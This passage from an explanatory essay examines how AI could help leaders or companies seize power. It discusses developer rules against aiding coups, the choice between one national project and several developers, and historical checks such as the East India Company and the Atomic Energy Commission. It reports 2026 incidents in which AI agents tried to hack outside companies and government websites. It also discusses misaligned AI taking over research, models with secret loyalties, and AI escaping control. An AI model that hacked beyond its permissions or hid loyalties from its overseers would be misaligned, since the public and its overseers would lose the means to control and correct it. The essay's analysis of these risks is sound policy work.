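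Developers can also train models to refuse to help with any illegitimate seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes this one of a few absolute rules. It compares Claude to the soldiers and employees whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past, and tells Claude to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

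OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks the instructions a model may receive, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. The document is less explicit about what a model should do if OpenAI itself ordered such a use.

A refusal of this kind could replace some of the protection that human staff now provide. Its main weakness is that the developer can train it away. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to resist correction or retraining through the company's legitimate processes, for good reason, since a model that fought its developer could be very dangerous if its training had gone wrong. But a leader who controlled those processes could use them to produce a more obedient version. The constitution also applies to general-use Claude models and does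 not fully cover some specialised ones that Anthropic trains.

Models may also fail to recognise a coup, because a model usually sees one task at a time and much of the work might look like ordinary lobbying or security research. Forethought therefore wants people to review records of use across many sessions. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities might each claim to be acting lawfully. A committee could interpret the rules for the AI, but if every military system deferred to it, the committee could stage a coup itself. Forethought's best answer is to test models in advance on a very large number of difficult cases, which would reduce the problem but not settle who has the final say.

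### Objections

One objection is that no developer stays ahead for long enough, since even open-weight models are only about four months behind. Forethought replies that once AI does most AI research, a few months could contain years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might hide how far ahead it was. This is possible, but METR measured only a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which would make a four-month lead equal to about eight months of earlier progress. Rivals that use AI will speed up too.

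The objection is strongest against scenarios in which a company head outwits or outguns a whole state. It is weak against scenarios in which a head of state orders the army's AI to obey him, because he already controls what the army buys and needs only AI good enough to replace soldiers.

Institutions may also resist. Generals have careers and oaths to protect, and armies test new weapons slowly. Courts and legislatures can object long before robots could be used in a coup. In 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but only about six months after the designation, and a war or an emergency might leave much less time. Forethought adds that leaders can weaken institutions gradually by using loyal AI to watch opponents and enforce the law selectively against them. This seems more likely than a sudden attack by robots, because elected leaders have often weakened institutions gradually without AI.

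Others worry more about AI that nobody controls. Pistillo and colleagues collected their figures on staff because they fear that a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, could take over research inside a company and pass its goals on to later models. The evidence for this danger is more direct than the evidence for coups. In 2026 AI agents at leading developers tried to hack outside companies and government websites, whereas no leader is known to have attempted a coup with AI.

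Good records, independent audits and a rule that several people must approve changes to training would hinder both people plotting a coup and a misaligned AI. But people who mainly fear misaligned AI want models that always accept correction, while those who mainly fear a coup want models that sometimes refuse their own developer. Anthropic's constitution tries to satisfy both by letting Claude refuse to take part in a coup but not fight back. This seems a sensible compromise, though whoever controls the training still ultimately decides how the model behaves.

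### One project or several

The best number of frontier developers also depends on which of the two dangers one is trying to reduce. A US congressional commission has called for a single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could spend more time on safety. It could also protect its models better from foreign spies, and perhaps prevent the AI itself from escaping. These are serious advantages if no competing developer will slow down alone.

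Forethought thinks concentrating AI development in a single project would make a coup considerably easier. Nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI might be too compromised to trust. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The army and the government would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all the AI they used. With several developers, one company's models can help monitor another's, provided the military buys from more than one, as the Pentagon does now.

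Having several AI developers protects less against a coup if their leaders cooperate, or if each supplies a different essential system. It also doesn't protect against a president who can pressure them all at once. If a government created a single project, Forethought would want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to what it built.

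Binding separate developers to common rules might provide much of the benefit of a merger. For example, the waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed would slow every frontier developer it covered without putting their models, chips and researchers under one person's control. It would not bind developers in China, but neither would an American merger. The regulator could still abuse its power, but it would be much less able to stage a coup than Reeves was, because it would not own the strongest AI.

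## Where comparisons with firms and states break down

Companies and governments misused power long before AI, and societies developed ways to limit that misuse. Owners, customers, competitors, lenders and courts constrain a company's managers. Voters, judges, rival branches of government and the need for willing supporters constrain a ruler. Most of these checks also apply to AI developers, but several depend on conditions that AI may remove.

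### What restrains a company's managers

In theory, managers answer to owners. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that managers of big American companies mostly no longer did. So many people held shares that nobody held enough to challenge the managers, who by their count controlled 44% of the 200 largest companies outside finance. AI developers differ from these companies in two ways. At SpaceX, one shareholder, Elon Musk, holds most of the votes, while at Anthropic and OpenAI, even the technology companies that invested heavily got no votes or board seats, according to Trento, in *Big Tech Is Creating AI ‘Communities of Interest’ Without Board Seats*.

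Even attentive owners protect outsiders only as a side effect of protecting their investment. A shareholder wants to avoid a scandal that would lower the share price, but has no financial reason to object to harm that costs the company nothing.

Customers can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He warned that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to fight for better service had already switched and the state covered the losses. Users who dislike a chatbot's politics may also leave quickly, so its developer may hear mainly from users who like them. People who don't use a chatbot can't put pressure on its developer by leaving, and many of the women whose photographs Grok altered had presumably never used it.

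Competition lets dissatisfied customers switch companies, but it can harm other people. If a precaution protects only people who aren't customers and delays a launch by two months, a company that skips it may gain customers. Competition may also be weaker than one would expect from the number of companies. Trento compares the technology companies' investments to the network of the banker J. P. Morgan, whose associates sat on the boards of companies that should have been competing. That network helped bring about the Clayton Act of 1914, which restricts companies from sharing directors, but that restriction doesn't apply to an investor without a board seat.

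Lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders, because they gain little if a gamble pays off and may lose everything if it fails. They can make limits on spending a condition of a loan, and would probably object to any risk that could bankrupt the company, including a risk to outsiders. But they also need the company to keep earning, so they may oppose a long pause.

Only liability law gives strangers a claim of their own. They have to show who harmed them and how, which is difficult if a criminal used the model or if the harm was a slight influence on millions of voters. The company also has to be able to pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. It would therefore reject a $20 billion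 precaution that removed the whole risk. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The problem is worst for the largest disasters, which many people fear most from AI.

### What restrains a ruler

Elections let people remove those in charge even if they own no shares and buy no products. Courts can overturn unlawful decisions, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. A leader usually needs somebody else's agreement because power is divided between a legislature, an executive and judges.

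These checks can address harms to outsiders, but they work slowly and mostly within one country. Voters choose a government every few years and cannot vote on individual model releases. Courts need a plaintiff and usually act after the harm has occurred. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, even when an American decision cuts off their access to a model.

Every ruler also needs supporters, even without elections. Selectorate theory explains a government's policies by how many supporters its leader needs. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out the theory at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power.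 In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the adult citizens, and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of voters. In a one-party state, they might be the party's members and its central committee.

Leaders can reward their supporters with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water, or with private goods that go only to those supporters, such as cash. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simple model of this choice.

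Suppose a country has 1,000 people, all of them in the selectorate, and a budget of $1 million. Clean water costs $300,000 and is worth $1,000 to each person. The leader can also pay supporters in cash, and keeps whatever is left.

A challenger will spend the whole budget to win. The best offer is clean water for everyone, plus the remaining $700,000 for the members of a new coalition. Nobody knows who will be in that coalition, so each person values the cash at $700 on average and the whole offer at $1,700. The leader must give each current supporter at least that much, and can do it in two ways. With *W* supporters, the cost is

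- $300,000 + $700 × *W* with clean water, or
- $1,700 × *W* in cash alone.

Cash alone is cheaper when the leader needs fewer than 300 supporters.

| Supporters needed | Clean water? | Cash for each supporter | Value to everyone else | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Yes | $700 | $1,000 each | $280,000 |
| 400 | Yes | $700 | $1,000 each | $420,000 |
| 200 | No | $1,700 | Nothing | $660,000 |
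| 10 | No | $1,700 | Nothing | $983,000 |

The leader is equally selfish in all four rows. Clean water disappears from the third row onwards, although it is worth more than three times its cost, because too few of the people it benefits matter to the leader.

Supporters also settle for less when they are easy to replace. If the selectorate doubled to 2,000 people and nothing else changed, each supporter would accept $1,350, because anyone who defected would be less likely to get a place in the challenger's coalition.

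The theory leaves out who is in the coalition, though ten judges might want different things from ten generals. It also leaves out a ruler's ability to frighten people as well as pay them. Critics also found a flaw in the statistics behind some of the original tests. The scholars who developed the theory accepted that criticism in 2008, but maintained that the size of the coalition still predicts which goods a government provides.

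In the model, institutions fix the size of the winning coalition. AI could shrink that coalition without constitutional change by doing the work of soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. The same could happen inside a company whose chief executive now depends on employees' support.

### The East India Company

The East India Company was a private company that came to rule a large part of India. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. According to *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), it became a territorial power in 1765, when it took over the finances of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. It soon had an army of about 30,000 men.

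At first the British state took a share of the proceeds, and under a 1769 agreement the Company owed it £400,000 a year. Ilbert points out that this deal was based on an expectation of enormous profits, while the Company was heading for bankruptcy. Its employees, however, were making fortunes from private trade, bribery and extortion. A parliamentary committee traced nearly £6 million in payments from Indian princes and others in Bengal between 1757 and 1766. Famine killed more than a third of Bengal's people in 1770, by Ilbert's account, yet the directors kept declaring dividends of 12% or more.

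Parliament gained real power over the Company when the Company ran out of money. In July 1772 the directors admitted that they were £1.3 million short of what they needed for the next three months, and in August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for a loan of at least £1 million. Parliament lent £1.4 million in 1773. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that, in exchange, the Company recognised the state's ultimate authority over its territories. The Company also had to limit its dividends and send its accounts to the Treasury twice a year. A second law, the Regulating Act, created a governor-general for Bengal, a council of four and a supreme court in Calcutta.

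The Regulating Act worked badly. It did not settle whether the council or the court had the final say, and the council once sent soldiers to drive off the court's sheriff. Shareholders could still overrule their directors, and they kept the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, in office after both the directors and the House of Commons wanted him recalled. Some members of Parliament also had large financial stakes in the Company and had influenced North while he prepared the Act, according to Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*.

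The India Act of 1784 was more effective. It set up a Board of Control, whose six government appointees could see all the Company's papers and rewrite its orders to India. Shareholders could no longer reverse a decision the Board had approved. Parliament also renewed the Company's charter for only 20 years at a time and removed some of its privileges at successive renewals, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a large uprising.

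Parliament took 8 years from the start of the Company's rule to intervene directly, 19 to set up close supervision, and 93 to end that rule. None of this made the Company or Parliament accountable to Indians, who had no vote in Britain. The Act of 1784 called conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but by 1856 the Company and its allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas.

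Ilbert thought that whenever a chartered company rules a large territory, its government soon has to take financial responsibility for it and control it directly. AI developers do not rule territory, but some have promised suppliers far more than they currently earn. If one needed a public rescue, the government could demand powers that the developer would never have granted voluntarily. But a government that waited 19 years to supervise developers closely would miss many generations of AI models.

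### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States government controlled nuclear technology from the start. A 1946 law gave the five-member Atomic Energy Commission a near monopoly over it, and private companies could not build reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

Secrecy left most of Congress unable to judge the Atomic Energy Commission's work. In July 1947, the commission told legislators that it could not describe several important parts of its programme in public (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). It discussed them with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both chambers. The committee was a powerful forum in Bovens's sense, since it could demand information and propose laws. But many of its members wanted more reactors sooner, so the legislators who knew most about the commission were often pressing it to go faster. In 1956, two of them proposed a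 law that would have required the commission to build six pilot plants, each with a different design.

The commission also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Doctors working for the wartime atomic bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994, found that in February 1947 a commission official had opposed releasing a report on two of the patients, partly because it might lead to "a devastating lawsuit". Staff at a government laboratory thought publication would not harm the national interest, but the commission still refused to release the report. The public could not get a fuller report on the injections until 1971, even though plutonium safety rules relied on its data.

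In 1947 the commission also wrote rules that required patients' consent and some prospect of medical benefit. It used these rules to decide which earlier experiments it could declassify. The plutonium injections had broken the rules, so the reports stayed secret. In public, the commission said that only national security justified secrecy.

Secrecy of this kind disables several checks at once, because patients cannot sue over an injection they don't know about and voters cannot punish anyone for it. *Building public trust*, the government's response to ACHRE, says that citizens cannot control public institutions without knowing what those institutions are doing and why. ACHRE accepted that some secrets were justified, but criticized officials for keeping others for public relations and for rarely asking when a justified secret would stop being necessary.

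Besides secrecy, another problem was that the law of 1954 told the commission both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. For example, the commission let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its safety advisers' reservations. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident released little radiation.

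By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two duties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation. President Ford signed the law that split the old commission that October, and its successors began work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The old commission had held the conflicting duties for about 20 years.

A single national AI project would probably face the same temptations, since officials would be checking a technology they had staked their careers on. Some of this conflict already exists at the National Security Agency, which wants to use AI models for hacking while its director decides which models need government review.

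### What is different about AI

The people who control AI can change it faster than the Company or the commission's reactors could be changed, and AI can replace more human work than either could. The Company ruled through soldiers and clerks, and the reactors stayed where engineers had built them.

A developer can withdraw a closed model from all its users at once, whereas people can keep driving a car after its maker stops selling it. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide less than five hours after receiving a letter from one cabinet member. This differs from the case that mainly interested Hirschman, in which customers leave a supplier. Satellite and cloud services carry a similar risk, but users who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

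One change can also alter every copy of a model that a developer hosts. A minister's order, by contrast, passes through thousands of officials, some of whom will delay, soften or leak it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) counts this discretion among the things that keep governments tied to human values. In May 2025, a single change to Grok's prompt affected its replies across X without passing through any such layer of officials. Central control also makes corrections quicker, if the person in charge wants to make them.

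Unlike ordinary products, an AI model can refuse a task. A soldier can also refuse, but nobody can quickly retrain a whole army. Claude's refusals have an effect similar to a soldier's, but Anthropic largely determines them through training, as a company determines its product's features. This combination is partly why two courts disagreed about how the law should treat Anthropic's limits.

AI may also replace the people who make it. A company that sells looms puts weavers out of work but still needs engineers to design the next loom. AI developers are trying to automate the design of AI as well, so their main product could directly weaken the check that their own employees provide.

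The mutual dependence of states and AI developers is less new. The British Treasury wanted the East India Company's money, and the Company later needed a loan from the state. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic likewise needed each other, even during their dispute. But officials may also need a developer's AI to inspect that developer's next model. That dependence is new, since Parliament could at least read the Company's letters without the Company's help.

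### When governments no longer need people's work

Citizens could lose power over a government even if nobody attempts a coup. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments and economies serve people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also depend on people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody is voting.

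Pay for human work makes up about 60% of the US economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer employees, and people would have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies produce. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and could staff their offices and armies with machines. They would then have much less practical reason to pay for schools or tolerate protest.

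Giving everyone an income might not restore the balance of power between citizens and their government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies and paid its citizens, the citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, similarly compares future governments to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on people's work. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue and 30% of Norway's. Corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, so Drago and Laine suggest that a large rise in that share, driven by AI companies, would be a warning sign.

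Drago and Laine's own evidence shows how differently rentier states can behave. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain welfare spending by the threats that rulers think they face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had a reason to buy support. If that explanation is right, AI surveillance and robot soldiers could remove such threats, and with them a ruler's reason to be generous.

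Norway is the best counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money. The broader evidence is disputed too. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument, since they do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies.

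Votes can protect people whose work a government does not need. But someone has to enforce election results, and so far that has been police and soldiers who are themselves citizens. Losing their economic leverage would be most dangerous for people if the government also no longer needed them as police and soldiers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' show a society drifting towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, new parties and laws. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička therefore expects fear of advanced AI to cause major conflict before the technology can replace most people,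 and that conflict could change how countries use it.

This is a good objection to any claim that the decline is inevitable. Opposition has already begun. In 2026, AI employees petitioned for a slower pace and many voters said that AI had influenced their choice. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise. Opposition is also likely to be most effective while people can still strike or resign, so it might prevent the decline only if it comes early.

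In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. That description of the danger seems fair for now, since AI cannot yet replace even the researchers who build it.

Drago and Laine want more democratic institutions, and technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful and is not centrally controlled. The Intelligence Curse also acknowledges that spreading powerful technology makes it easier for someone to cause havoc, and that fear of havoc gives governments a reason to centralise control again. The dispute over open-weight models is an early version of this problem.

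### Older checks that still work

AI developers still depend on others for money, chips and electricity, so investors and suppliers can slow them down, though they usually do so for commercial reasons. Ordinary law also constrains developers when a harm has an identifiable victim and breaks an existing rule, as with Grok's sexualised images. No developer has an army, and leaders of democracies still have to win elections.

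The Board of Control is a better model for supervising an AI developer than its association with the East India Company might suggest. The Company remained privately owned, but the Board could read all its papers and change an order before the Company sent it. The evaluators Dario Amodei has proposed placing inside AI companies would have similar access. They would also need the power to stop a decision, or a public body that could act quickly on what they found. The Company's expiring charter was also useful, because it forced the Company to return to Parliament and justify its privileges. Legislators could give frontier developers licences that expire after two years, rather than the charter's twenty.

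The Atomic Energy Commission's history supports separating the officials who promote or use AI from those who judge whether it is safe. It also supports setting time limits on secrecy. Just before the commission took over, a government committee advised that most nuclear information should become public within years, not decades, but officials often left it secret indefinitely. For AI, the right limit may be months. Once open-weight models have caught up with a closed one, keeping the closed model's old safety tests secret does little to stop attackers and mainly protects the developer from criticism.
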